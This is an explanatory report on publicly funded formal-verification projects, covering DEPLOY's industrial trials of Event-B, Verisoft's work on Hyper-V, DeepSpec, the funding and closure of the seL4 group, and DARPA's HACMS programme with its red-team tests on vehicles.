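Newcastle University counts 15 partners in DEPLOY. The total budget was €18 million, according to CORDIS's *Academia and industry join forces to make technology more resilient*. The EU covered about 69% of it. The project's director, Alexander Romanovsky, said the industrial partners were paying half of their own costs, which he took as a sign that they were serious.

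B was designed for developing software, while Event-B describes a whole system, including the parts that no program controls. A model consists of variables, an invariant and events. Each event has a condition for when it can happen and an action that changes the variables. One of the systems in DEPLOY was a car's start/stop system, which turns the engine off at a red light unless the battery is too low. In a much simplified version, c is the battery's charge and t is the lowest acceptable charge:

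- Invariant: if the engine is off, then c ≥ t.
- Event "stop": when the engine is on and c ≥ t, turn the engine off.
- Event "drain": when the engine is off, reduce c by 1.

The tool requires a proof that each event preserves the invariant. The first event does, because it happens only when c ≥ t, but the second can break it. If c equals t, the charge falls to t − 1 while the engine is still off. In a purely software model, the developer could forbid the event in that case, but a battery drains whether or not the model allows it. The designer therefore has to change the requirement, for example by letting the charge fall slightly below t as long as the engine restarts soon. The failed proof exposes this gap in the requirements before anyone has written any code. It also exposes a weakness of Event-B, which has no built-in way to express "soon".

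### What the companies did with it

The project was meant to involve five industries. The original partner list in ERCIM News included Nokia, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP as a subcontractor. Telecoms had dropped out by the end, leaving Bosch, Siemens, Space Systems Finland and the business software company SAP. Staff at these companies wrote most of Romanovsky and Jones (2012), in *Final Assessment and Integration Results*, which is much more candid than the project's publicity.

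**Bosch** began with switches and buttons, then moved on to a cruise control and finally the start/stop system. Its engineers spent about 300 hours reorganising the cruise control requirements, which cut the total by more than 40%. Translating them into Event-B then took about 120 days. For the start/stop system, the team first described the behaviour as a state machine, and the translation took 45 days. The state machine probably explains only part of the shorter time, because this was a different system and the engineers had more practice.

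Bosch had more trouble with the tools and the modelling language than with proof. The start/stop model produced 4,215 proof obligations, and the tools proved about 90% of them automatically. Of the 425 that people had to prove, 400 took less than a minute each and only 13 took more than an hour. But the Rodin tool crashed, engineers could not properly work on a model in parallel, and proofs had no version control. Event-B also could not practically describe a controller that continuously adjusts to what it measures, such as a cruise control. After four years Bosch called the method promising but said these problems had to be solved before full deployment.

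Mazzara, Jones and Iliasov (2016), in *Lessons from DEPLOYment*, recall that the tool developers were surprised by which missing features the companies considered essential. For instance, an academic model might represent a message as a single symbol, while an industrial one had to include dozens of attributes. The developers built at least four additional tools for Bosch, but the first versions did not meet the company's expectations.

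**Siemens** already used B to develop software for driverless trains and wanted to apply Event-B one level higher, to the safety of the whole train control system. Its engineers soon realised that a proof which assumes equipment never fails is of little use. Once they allowed for failures, some safety properties were very likely to hold but no longer certain. They could add probabilities to a single model but not to a chain of refinements. The company's system engineers also did not want to change how they worked, and thought formal methods were very hard to learn.

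Siemens got what it needed from a different tool, the model checker ProB. Engineers must check the data describing each metro line against hundreds of safety rules. In July 2008 Siemens sent ProB's researchers in Düsseldorf 23,000 lines of B for the San Juan metro to see whether ProB could do this. Siemens had already found four errors by hand, which took one person about a month, but did not tell the researchers. ProB's checks took 17 minutes, and by December it was reporting four errors, which the researchers at first thought were caused by a fault in ProB.

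Siemens built ProB into its own validation tool and used it on all its projects at the time, including Paris line 1. Checking a project took two or three hours instead of two or three days, and needed a B expert only when something failed. On São Paulo's line 4, ProB also checked rules that had crashed the previous prover. It found a violation, which Siemens decided was not critical.

CORDIS's *Keep it simple* credits Event-B with software running on the Paris and Barcelona metros, but the assessment by Siemens staff describes only prototypes in Event-B. On working lines, Siemens was using ProB to check data against rules written in the older B method, which it had used for more than 15 years.

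**Space Systems Finland** modelled part of the software for two instruments on BepiColombo, a European mission to Mercury. The modelling exposed ambiguities in the requirements, which the company corrected, though it could not say whether a careful reading would also have found them. It then modelled a system for controlling a spacecraft's orientation and orbit, but stopped in January 2010 because proving the properties of interest took too much work. For a later version that used several computers, ProB could check a protocol with two participants but ran out of memory with three.

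Nearly a third of the company's staff tried the tools. But the company could not show that the benefits would justify the effort, so none of its commercial projects were using the tools when DEPLOY ended.

SAP decided from the start that its developers would never see Event-B. They drew diagrams of business processes as usual, software translated the diagrams into a formal model, and ProB generated test cases from the model. Seven development teams tried this after a two-hour workshop and about an hour of further help per person. Only one of their 47 requests for improvements concerned how the tool generated tests. SAP then decided to introduce the tool across a whole product area.

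SAP planned the widest adoption of the four companies, but it was using formal models to produce better tests, not proofs. It reported that it was usually very difficult to prove that one model correctly refined another. The hidden machinery still needed specialists, and SAP was unsure whether its ordinary developers could ever take over from the researchers.

### Training and documentation

Teaching was another weak point. Basin and Hoang write in *Technology Transfer* that the universities had planned one or two weeks of initial training but gave a three-day course, mainly because the companies would not release their engineers for longer. Halfway through the project, one company complained that engineers could not start using the tools from the documentation alone. Six months of work on a new handbook followed. Basin and Hoang attribute the problem to incentives, since universities give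 researchers credit for publications but often not for manuals. A company selling the tools would have had a clear reason to write one.

### What happened to the tools

In 2009, Rodin's developers hoped that running it as an open-source project would help guarantee its future, according to the University of Southampton's *Rodin User and Developer*. In practice, a series of public grants has kept it going. The EU paid for a follow-up project, ADVANCE, in which the train maker Alstom and the software firm Critical Software tried the tools on transport and energy systems. When ADVANCE ended, the partners were looking for more money to continue development, Railway Technology reported. By June 2025 the French research agency ANR was supporting the work, according to *Rodin 3.10 and its plug-ins* (Verdier, Voisin and Ait-Sadoune, 2025). Version 3.10 has since come out, and Event-B's website announced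 a thirteenth Rodin workshop for May 2026.

The number of users is hard to establish. Newcastle counted over 800,000 downloads between 2008 and 2013, while Southampton's *Cost-effective assurance for industrial software systems through open source formal modelling* counts just over 10,000 for the version released in January 2018. More than 200 people answered a survey during DEPLOY, and *Final Dissemination/Exploitation Report* (Lecomte, Romanovsky and colleagues, 2012) concludes that the typical user was an academic researcher.

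Between 2014 and 2020, Southampton's consultancy earned over £600,000 from formal methods contracts with companies and agencies. That is roughly £90,000 a year, which might have paid for one engineer but not a development team. Some of this was public money too, since the customers included AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, and Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory.

ProB has done better commercially. ClearSy, which maintains the B tools used on Paris line 14, began checking railway data with ProB in 2014 and reports that this can be up to 100 times faster than checking by hand. Thales built its own checker on ProB and uses it routinely on signalling projects. Both companies got their tools approved under the European railway software standard.

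### Shift2Rail and Europe's Rail

The EU's later rail funding went through partnerships with the industry. Shift2Rail, set up in 2014, had a budget of about €920 million, roughly half of it from the EU. Europe's Rail replaced it in 2021. Formal methods were a very small part of both.

ASTRail, a Shift2Rail project that ran from 2017 to 2019, compared existing tools. Ferrari, Mazzanti and colleagues (2021) evaluated 13 of them in *Systematic Evaluation and Usability Analysis of Formal Tools for Railway System Design* and asked railway practitioners to try seven. Ferrari and colleagues found that the main obstacle was fitting the tools into a company's existing development process, which had also been one of Bosch's complaints. ASTRail's successor, 4SECURail, ran from 2019 to 2021 and studied the costs and benefits of using formal methods to specify how signalling equipment from different suppliers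 should communicate.

That question matters because the suppliers all work from shared European standards, and an error in a standard can affect every product built to it. In 2017, Thales Austria used Rodin to check a proposed standard for running trains closer together, while Thales Germany and the railway Deutsche Bahn tested it with ProB. Both found problems, which led to improvements in the revised text. No supplier would have gained much from paying for this alone.

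### Verisoft and Microsoft's Hyper-V

Germany's research ministry funded Verisoft, the most ambitious European attempt to prove a complete computer system correct. The project, led by Saarland University, ran from 2003 to 2007. Its researchers designed a processor, a compiler and a small operating system to be verified, and did much of the proving in Isabelle. Because they controlled the design, they could simplify any part that was too hard to verify.

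Its successor, Verisoft XT, ran until 2010 and tried to verify commercial software written outside the project. The main target was Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs several operating systems on one server and keeps them apart. Hyper-V had about 100,000 lines of C and 5,000 lines of assembly code (Leinenbach and Santen, *Verifying the Microsoft Hyper-V Hypervisor with VCC*, 2009). Verifying that much code would take about 2,200 person-years by the rule of thumb derived from seL4, in which effort grows with the square of a program's size. The team hoped to avoid this with VCC, a Microsoft tool that checks C code one function at a time. A programmer states what each function requires and guarantees, and an automatic solver tries to prove that the code complies.

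The project did not finish verifying Hyper-V. Cohen, Paul and Schmaltz (2013) write in *Theory of Multi Core Hypervisor Verification* that it had verified "crucial and tricky portions" by 2010, but was far from having even a paper theory of why the whole program was correct. VCC assumes, for example, that memory behaves as a C programmer expects. A hypervisor has to set up that memory itself, so somebody must prove separately that it does so correctly. Researchers worked out much of the missing theory in the two years after the project ended, when there was no longer a large team to apply it to Hyper-V.

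Microsoft contributed researchers, its tool and the source code of an important product, so it clearly saw some value in the work. But it had been selling Hyper-V since 2008, two years before the project ended, so it evidently did not need a complete proof to find customers.

### DeepSpec

In 2016 the NSF began paying $10 million over five years for DeepSpec, a project at Princeton, Yale, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT. The grant was one of the foundation's "expeditions", large awards for ambitious computing research. By then developers had verified compilers, kernels and cryptographic programs, but they had written the specifications separately, so the proofs could seldom be combined.

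Appel, Beringer and colleagues (2017), in *The science of deep specification*, argue that a specification should be "two-sided". Suppose a web server runs on an operating system, which runs on a processor. The chain of proofs needs three steps:

1. The processor satisfies specification P.
2. On any processor that satisfies P, the operating system satisfies Q.
3. On any operating system that satisfies Q, the server satisfies R.

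Together these show that the server satisfies R on the real machine. But the argument fails if the kernel's developers prove one version of Q and the server's developers assume another, for example if they disagree about what happens when a network connection closes halfway through a message. Using the same Q in both proofs exposes the disagreement.

Each university brought work it had already started. Yale had CertiKOS, an operating system kernel that several processors can run at once. Gu, Shao and colleagues (2016) proved in Rocq that its 6,500 lines of C and assembly code do what their specification requires. They divided the kernel into layers and proved each one using only the specification of the layer below. DARPA had also supported CertiKOS, so the credit does not belong to DeepSpec alone. Two of the kernel's developers later founded the security company CertiK. Princeton contributed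 the Verified Software Toolchain, a set of tools for proving C programs correct in Rocq. It uses the same definition of C as the CompCert compiler, so its proofs also apply to the code CompCert produces.

The web server was meant to bring these pieces together. Koh, Li and colleagues (2019) first verified a very simple server in C, which stores one client's message and sends it to the next client. They had to assume how the operating system's network functions behaved. Zhang, Honoré and colleagues (2021) verified a more useful server that stores and retrieves data over a subset of HTTP, the protocol of the web, and connected its assumptions about those functions to specifications at the level of the CertiKOS kernel. This was progress on step 3 and its link to step 2, but the server was a research demonstration and did not compete with the servers that run the web.

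A single group at MIT produced the most complete chain. Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) proved one theorem covering a processor, a compiler, device drivers and an application that switches a light on or off in response to network messages. The system is tiny, but the proof extends from the program down to the design of the processor, which was the aim of ProCoS.

After DeepSpec's funding ended, researchers, including some who had moved to other universities, continued to develop the project's Verified Software Toolchain. DeepSpec also ran summer schools and supported free textbooks on Rocq that universities around the world now use. The summer schools and textbooks may prove as important as the software, because a shortage of trained people had held back verification since the 1970s.

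### The NSF after DeepSpec

The NSF's next programme, Formal Methods in the Field, began in 2018 and funded smaller teams. Each team had to include a specialist in formal methods and a specialist in another area, such as networks or operating systems. The main grants were typically limited to $750,000 over four years. A separate kind of grant provided up to $100,000 to make an existing research tool usable by others, a cost that the DEPLOY consortium had discovered too late.

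The NSF then became a less predictable funder. In 2025 it cancelled more than a thousand grants, mostly for work on diversity, misinformation and science education, and the White House proposed cutting the agency's 2026 budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of that cut in January 2026. The cancellations and proposed cuts did not particularly target formal methods, but a team planning a five-year proof has to consider whether its grant will last.

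### Consortia and single teams

Consortia were good at showing where a method failed. Four companies in different industries tested Event-B more severely than its inventors could have, and published the results. A team that works with one friendly customer, as the developers of Astrée did with Airbus, learns much more about that customer's problems but little about anyone else's.

The breadth also made the tools less compatible, because different universities wrote the plug-ins for Rodin and nobody was responsible for making them work together. SAP wanted to divide a large model into parts with one plug-in and check it with ProB, but ProB did not recognise the division and failed. Basin and Hoang also warn that academic partners with different research interests can pull a project in different directions.

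Michael Leuschel and Michael Butler developed ProB at Southampton before either European grant began, and Leuschel continued working on it after he moved to Düsseldorf in 2005. DEPLOY paid for improvements and, more importantly, brought in Siemens, which had a real problem and 23,000 lines of code. The consortium gave ProB its industrial use, but the tool depended on Leuschel, who had a permanent post and worked on it both before and after the grant.

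## Australia's funding of seL4 and its withdrawal

seL4 is the microkernel whose costs served as a yardstick in earlier sections. A team in Sydney proved it correct in 2009 at NICTA, a research institute that the Australian government had set up in 2003. The government later stopped funding NICTA, and in 2021 the agency that had absorbed it closed the team. The team's members kept looking for money, so the case gives some idea of who will pay for a proved system once its original funder has left.

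### What the team proved

A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can defeat every other protection in the computer. Under seL4, one program can affect another only if it holds a "capability", an unforgeable token for a particular piece of memory or communication channel.

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe the first proof, which they wrote in the proof assistant Isabelle. It connects three descriptions of the kernel. For the scheduler, the part that decides which program runs next, they look roughly like this:

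1. The abstract specification says what the kernel does: pick any program that is ready to run, or stay idle.
2. The executable specification says how: search the waiting queues from the highest priority to the lowest and take the first program that is ready.
3. The C code does the same with pointers and arrays.

The team's operating system developers wrote a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and a tool translated it into Isabelle as the executable specification. They then wrote the C version by hand so that it would run fast.

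The proof is a refinement, as in the B method. Every step in a more detailed description must match a step allowed by the more abstract description above it. For example, the scheduler picks the first ready program in its queues, and the abstract specification allows it to pick any ready program. The queues repeat information that the kernel also stores elsewhere, so the team had to prove that the two copies always agree. This is one of more than 150 invariants the team proved, and proving invariants took about 80% of the work on the first refinement.

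The result rules out crashes and endless loops in the kernel, as well as attacks that send it malformed requests, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144. In one, the code checked for the wrong value when determining whether a device was waiting for attention.

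*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that the team next proved integrity, which means that a program cannot change data without permission. This took 7.4 person-months. The team could do the proof on the abstract specification, which is much simpler than the code, because refinement carries the property down to the code.

Confidentiality, which means that a program cannot learn another's secrets, was harder to prove. Suppose a specification lets a public variable end up as either 0 or 1. A program that sets it to 0 when a secret bit is 1, and to 1 otherwise, satisfies the specification but reveals the secret. The team therefore had to remove such free choices from the abstract specification and repair the earlier proofs. This took 18.5 person-months, and the confidentiality proof itself took 20.4.

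The last step was to show that the compiled kernel behaves as the C code specifies. The seL4 team did this by checking the output of an ordinary compiler, rather than proving a compiler correct as CompCert's developers did. Gernot Heiser, the team's founder, explains on his blog, microkerneldude, that tools convert the C code and the compiled code into a common form that records the order of their operations. Automatic solvers then help to prove that the two match.

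This removed the compiler from the list of assumptions. The proofs still assume that the hardware, assembly code, start-up code and cache management are correct. The confidentiality proof also requires that devices do not write directly to memory and that the timer is the only device that can interrupt the processor. It establishes very little about timing, so one program might still learn something about another by measuring how long its own work takes. In 2014 the proofs covered only certain ARM processors, and the version of seL4 for Intel chips had none.

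### What the proofs cost

The 2014 paper gives the most detailed account of the effort:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Specifications and correctness proof for seL4 | 11.5 |
| Proof of a faster way to pass messages | 0.4 |
| Integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Compiled code | 2 |

People cite different totals because they add up different rows. The usual figure of 20 person-years covers the tools and the correctness proof. The older, rougher figure of 25 includes the kernel itself and some exploratory work. A post on the seL4 mailing list recommends the 2014 paper instead.

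SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* gives a higher figure of about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines. All the rows except the first add up to 27, so the figure probably covers all the proofs but not the kernel. The 9,300 lines are the 8,700 lines of C plus 600 of assembly. But the proofs did not cover the assembly or 1,200 lines of start-up code, which leaves 7,500 verified lines, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*.

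The cost per line has caused more confusion. The 2009 paper compared seL4's cost with an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for certification at EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria. At that rate, a kernel of seL4's size would cost $87 million, and slides from NICTA (2009) compared this with a project cost of $6 million. The 2014 paper called the $10,000 an "embarrassing typo" for $1,000, which reduces the conventional cost to $8.7 million. It put the cost of the kernel and its correctness proof at $362 per line, or about $3.1 million, and estimated that a similar kernel built with the same tools would cost $127 per line.

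The corrected comparison still favours proof, but by a factor of 1.5 to 3 instead of more than 14. It is also slightly unfair, because the rule of thumb covers a certification process that the seL4 figures leave out. The safest conclusion is that proving this kernel correct cost no more than conventional certification would have, and gave stronger evidence about the code.

The team also had to keep the proofs up to date. A redesign of the scheduler to shorten its worst delays took nine person-months to verify. The specifications and proofs grew from about 200,000 lines in 2009 to 480,000 by 2014, and a computer rechecked them after every change.

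### From NICTA to Data61

The federal communications department and the Australian Research Council funded NICTA through a programme for a national centre of excellence in computing. The seL4 papers acknowledge this support but do not state the amount. In *A Story of Betrayal* (microkerneldude, 2022), Heiser recalls that the institute encouraged risk and a long-term view. He also credits its success to having enough specialists in operating systems and formal methods working as one team. A pilot project began in late 2004, and the main work followed from April 2005 to July 2009.

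NICTA released seL4 as open source in 2014. The federal government then stopped funding the institute, which merged with part of CSIRO, the national science agency, to form a unit called Data61. The seL4 team's own accounts give dates from 2015 to 2017 for the merger. Heiser's *The seL4 Foundation* says that from then on, the money for seL4 came mostly from DARPA and industry.

Heiser's account of the following years is angry and one-sided, but specific. The group, now called Trustworthy Systems, had saved money to cover the gap after DARPA's project on securing a helicopter ended in early 2017. CSIRO took these reserves and let fixed-term jobs expire, and the core team lost more than a quarter of its staff in a year. Large new projects arrived in 2017. When several neared their end in 2020, Data61 stopped paying for staff it had asked the University of New South Wales (UNSW) to hire. It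 also returned the second year of a US Air Force grant that it had already accepted. Both rounds of cuts made the group badly late on a project for an outside funder. The group had more than 50 people in 2019 and fewer than 20 two years later (Trustworthy Systems, 2021).

CSIRO commissioned a study of its cybersecurity research while this was going on. The Centre for International Economics' *Impact Analysis of CSIRO Cybersecurity Research* (2020) gives these figures for Trustworthy Systems alone, in millions of Australian dollars:

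| Financial year | Costs | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3.49 | 4.19 |
| 2019 | 4.18 | 4.90 |
| 2020 | 4.19 | 4.60 |
| Total | 11.86 | 13.69 |

The group thus recovered 115% of its costs. But the revenue includes a share of the $19.8 million that the National Innovation and Science Agenda, a government programme, provided to Data61's three main security groups. The study does not break down that sum by group, so its figures do not show whether customers alone covered the cost of Trustworthy Systems.

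The list of customers also covers all three groups. These customers paid $27.9 million over the three years, and 42% of it came from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The next largest were the European company Hensoldt Cyber, with 11%, and three US aerospace companies, Rockwell Collins, United Technologies and Boeing, with about 20% between them. Some of the aerospace money may have come from the US government, since Rockwell Collins was working with Data61 on a DARPA project. The study also contains careless inconsistencies. Its summary gives CSIRO's spending on the three groups as $33.8 million, but the figures in its detailed table add up to $25.3 million.

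It quotes a 2019 CSIRO evaluation that put the benefits of the group's research at between $93 million and $276 million for 2018 to 2028. About 90% of this depends on the assumption that seL4-based software would be used in 10 to 30% of the places where Australian data breaches occur. The rest, $9 million to $24 million, comes from one product, a device that lets defence staff view networks of different classifications on a single screen. The totals are therefore weak evidence of the group's value, but CSIRO had them when it decided to close the group.

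### The closure and CSIRO's reasons

In early May 2021 the group announced that it had extended the proof for RISC-V, a newer type of processor, down to the compiled code. Later that month CSIRO told the group's staff that they would move to AI projects or lose their jobs. A spokesperson called formal methods "a mature area of technology" that was "now well supported outside the organisation", according to iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*. The group's closure was part of a restructuring that affected up to 70 people at Data61. The government had just set aside $50 million for a national AI centre there. Heiser told InnovationAus that an agency interested only in AI would naturally find the group "surplus to requirements".

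In June, CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, gave the Australian Senate a further reason. He said that because seL4 was mature and open source, it was "difficult to see an opportunity to build an industry in Australia" from it (quoted in microkerneldude, *There’s more to it, Dr Marshall!*, 2021). This is a reasonable concern for an agency that has to show national benefits, since foreign companies can use the kernel as freely as Australian ones. But because any company can use it freely, each has a reason to let others pay for the research.

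Heiser's post on microkerneldude, *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done*, replied to the claim of maturity. He wrote that the kernel was ready for use, but nobody had proved that it could stop leaks through timing, and the team still had to verify a version for multicore processors. Most of the software that would run on it also had no proof. On AI, he noted that the car makers Li Auto and NIO had chosen seL4 as the base for their self-driving systems, because good driving decisions are of little use if an attacker can override them.

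Later events support part of each argument. Heiser wrote in 2022 that industry was now paying for most of seL4's development and deployment, which is close to what CSIRO had said. But the research was not finished. According to Trustworthy Systems, a member of the group gave a talk in June 2026 on obstacles to proving that seL4 prevents timing leaks.

### Who paid afterwards

Less than two weeks after the closure became public, UNSW's computer science school agreed to support the group until the end of the year. iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline* mentions reports that several buyers, including Li Auto and Singapore's public research agency A*STAR, had been interested in acquiring the team.

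By the time the group was rescued, its leading verification specialists had left, in April, to found the company Proofcraft. Many experienced operating system engineers left after them, and one outside funder abandoned its project when Data61 closed the group. Even so, Heiser reported in microkerneldude's *TS in 2022* (2022) that he had raised more research money in ten months than in any previous year. Most of the group's support came from government organisations.

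Foreign governments provided some of the funding. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre agreed in June 2022 to fund work on seL4, according to Trustworthy Systems' *TS News* (2022). In 2024 DARPA began paying for another project, in which the group was part of a team led by Collins Aerospace. Private funding included a gift from Google in December 2022 for research on a secure general-purpose operating system.

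According to Trustworthy Systems, by late 2025 the group had a project to extend the proofs from the kernel to LionsOS, an operating system built on it. The group is also "re-establishing" its analysis of the kernel's longest possible delays, which it first completed in the NICTA years, according to the programme of the seL4 Summit (2026).

The kernel had some protection from the withdrawal. In 2020 the group had set up the seL4 Foundation, a non-profit body under the Linux Foundation, to coordinate development and attract money from industry. Vanessa Teague, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, said after the closure that the foundation freed seL4 from "the vagaries of government funding". That was true of the code and its community, which several organisations now supported, but the group still needed government money for its research.

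### What block funding made possible

An ordinary grant could have paid for the first proof. The proof took a little over four years and cost a few million dollars, while the European project DEPLOY ran for about as long and received €12.4 million. But a grant committee would have taken a considerable risk, because researchers had been trying to prove an operating system kernel correct for 30 years. It would also have had to fund a lot of preparation, since the reusable tools and libraries took 9 of the 20.5 person-years and most of the verification team's effort in the first phase. A contractor with a deadline for a proved kernel would have had good reason to cut this work short.

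Later additions cost much less because they built on the original correctness proof and its tools, so grants and contracts could pay for them. Hensoldt Cyber funded the proof of the compiled code on RISC-V, and an Australian Research Council grant funded the integrity proof for the same architecture.

Block funding can also keep a team together between contracts. Heiser describes outside money as "lumpy" and argues that an institute cannot lay off highly trained people and expect to rehire them a year later. But a permanent public institute does not guarantee that stability. At Data61, managers controlled the group's reserves and had other priorities. At UNSW the group depends on grants and contracts, but Heiser says it is more stable there because he decides how to spend the money he raises.

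The closure partly tests whether seL4 depended on public money. When CSIRO withdrew, companies took on much of the development, but UNSW, a public university, rescued the research, and governments then paid for most of it. This suggests that the research needed public funders, though not any particular one. A company might still have paid for it, but UNSW acted so quickly that the interested buyers hardly had time to make an offer.

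## DARPA's HACMS programme and the helicopter test

The helicopter project that helped support the seL4 team after NICTA lost its federal funding was part of HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). DARPA ran this programme from 2012 to 2017 to develop vehicle software that remote attackers could not take over. Its mission contracts required the researchers to deliver working vehicles every 18 months, which a red team then tried to break into.

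### The problem and the teams

In 2010 and 2011, researchers led by Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed that attackers could replace the software in an ordinary car, and could do so in four ways without touching it. Most of the weaknesses were not new. Pike (2016), in *Hints for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical System Design*, notes that programmers had known about the most common kind, in which a program writes past the end of an area of memory, since at least 1972. DARPA's slides for a meeting with bidders, *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012), had the slogan "Making sure you are in control of your vehicle".

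Kathleen Fisher started the programme, and John Launchbury and Raymond Richards managed it after her. Their 2017 paper, *The HACMS program*, explains why DARPA thought proof had become practical. Automatic solvers had become much faster. On the same machine, the best solver from 2011 solved 80 competition problems in 40 seconds, while the best from 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds. They also write that the existence of seL4 and the CompCert compiler was crucial to the decision to fund HACMS. Public institutes in Australia and France had already spent years on those two systems, so HACMS's short deadlines depended on longer-term public funding elsewhere.

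The programme assumed an attacker who knew everything about a vehicle, including its source code, but had no physical access to it. DARPA focused on remote attacks because one attacker could use them against many vehicles at once. The programme also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

HACMS covered four vehicles: a quadcopter, a helicopter, a ground robot and an American-built car. The quadcopter was open source, so everyone in the programme could study it. The helicopter was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, which can fly itself but has room for two pilots. Only researchers with links to Boeing had access to it.

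Rockwell Collins led the team for the two aircraft. With the University of Minnesota, it built tools for checking a whole system's design. Galois created programming languages and used them to write SMACCMPilot, the quadcopter's autopilot. The seL4 team provided operating systems, and Boeing adapted the Little Bird.

### What DARPA spent

DARPA's yearly budget books give an amount for the past year, a plan for the current year and a request for the next. A request can differ widely from the final amount, so the table lists them separately.

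| Fiscal year | Latest plan or request, $ million | Final amount, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | – | 8.3 |
| 2013 | 16.1 (plan) | 16.1 |
| 2014 | 23.1 (plan) | 23.9 |
| 2015 | 24.0 (plan) | – |
| 2016 | 34.5 (request) | 20.5 |
| 2017 | 13.0 (plan) | 10.3 |

The amount for 2012 comes from DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2013). That money paid mainly for choosing targets and sketching a design, since the aircraft team's contract began in August 2012. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014) confirms the figure for 2013 and lists a request for $29.0 million for 2015, which DARPA later reduced to the planned $24.0 million.

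The largest gap is in 2016, when the programme received 41% less than DARPA had requested, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2017). DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018) gives the final amount for 2017 and lists no funding for later years.

The final amounts, excluding 2015, add up to $79 million. If spending in 2015 matched the plan, the total was about $103 million. This is more than 30 times the estimated cost of seL4 and its correctness proof, but it paid for four vehicles, many new tools and repeated attacks by experts. The budget books do not break down the total by vehicle or contractor, so they do not show what it cost to secure the helicopter.

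### How the design worked

Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the aircraft team's final report, describes a method of checking the design, writing safe components, keeping them apart, and generating the finished system from the checked design.

To check the design, engineers listed the software's components and the connections between them. They gave each component a contract stating what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees in return. A model checker then tested whether the contracts together implied the property they wanted. One argument for the Little Bird, much simplified, goes like this:

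1. The authentication component passes on a message only if it comes from an authorised ground station.
2. The permission component passes on a navigation command only if it arrived through the authentication component and the station currently has permission to fly the aircraft.
3. Navigation commands can reach the flight computer only through the permission component.

The flight computer therefore never receives a navigation command from an unauthorised station, or from one without permission to fly. The model checker can prove this without examining the code inside each component, which keeps the number of states manageable. But the guarantee holds only if every component keeps its contract and there is no other route to the flight computer.

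Galois's languages dealt with part of the first risk. Engineers usually write vehicle software in C, which can behave in surprising ways. Pike gives an example based on a real bug that his team found while moving an autopilot to a different processor. In C, 10 − 250 is −240, but the result becomes 16 if the program converts it to a single byte. A test of whether the difference is greater than zero can therefore pass or fail depending on that conversion, which is easy to miss.

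Ordinary languages also let a program run forever or keep allocating more memory, and no automatic method can predict the behaviour of every such program. Galois's language Ivory removes some of this freedom, so its tools can guarantee that every Ivory program uses memory safely. The tools translate the program into a restricted form of C and add checks for errors such as numbers that grow too large. A related language, Tower, generates the code that connects components.

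Many attacks exploit mistakes in parsers, the routines that turn incoming messages into data a program can use. Fisher and colleagues report that the aircraft team proved the quadcopter would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message, which rules out a large class of attacks. DARPA's official case study, *HACMS*, makes the broader claim that verification ensured parsers behaved as intended for all possible inputs.

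seL4 dealt with the risk of another route to the flight computer. Because the kernel keeps components apart, a route missing from the design should also be missing from the running system. Software called Trusted Build then produced the kernel's settings and the connecting code from the same design that the engineers had checked. Rockwell Collins did not prove this software correct. It argued that the translations were simple enough for people to see that the result matched the design.

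### Which parts the team proved

The Little Bird has a flight computer, which controls its flight, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs equipment such as the camera. The mission computer originally ran one large program on Linux, so an attacker who got into any part of it could reach the rest.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the seL4 team, explains how Boeing's engineers changed this in stages. They first put the whole program into a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on top of seL4. This added no security, but it let them split the program into several virtual machines with few, narrow connections between them. They then rewrote the most important parts as small programs that ran directly on seL4. They left the camera software on Linux in its own virtual machine, because rewriting it would have taken too much work for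 the benefit.

The article says plainly that proof covered far from all of the software. The level of assurance varied from part to part:

| Part | What the team established |
|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | Proof that the code meets its specification, plus security proofs |
| Kernel settings | Proof that they match the intended connections |
| Program that applies the settings at start-up | Proof about a model of it, not its code |
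| Code that carries messages between components | Proof for one type of connection |
| Geofence, which keeps the helicopter inside a set area | Proof that it works correctly |
| Mission manager, encryption and ground link | Memory safety, but no proof that they do the right thing |
| Network software | Ordinary careful programming |
| Camera software | Nothing, only isolation from the rest |

The isolation allowed the components to have such different levels. An attacker who controlled the network software could alter or insert messages, but could not forge a command without the encryption keys. An attacker who controlled the camera software could send false data to the mission manager, which checked the data it received.

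No single theorem covered the whole helicopter. The seL4 team used informal argument to connect the separate proofs to the overall security claim, although they thought a complete theorem was feasible. The kernel proofs also varied by processor. For ARM processors with special support for virtual machines, the article claims a current proof that the kernel is correct, but not that it has the further security properties.

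### The attacks on the quadcopter and the Little Bird

The red team first tested the unmodified vehicles, with six weeks of unrestricted access to each vehicle, its documents and its source code. It found serious weaknesses in all four. It could take control of the quadcopter in flight, and it could have crashed the Little Bird or sent it anywhere. According to DARPA, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune.

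Three Galois engineers, working with the rest of the aircraft team, then had 18 months to produce a secure autopilot. They had to create its programming languages, drivers, encrypted communications and flight controls. The team delivered the new quadcopter after 16 months. It could do almost everything the original could, although the team had rebuilt only about 80% of the feature for following a planned route. According to DARPA, about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of code were rewritten.

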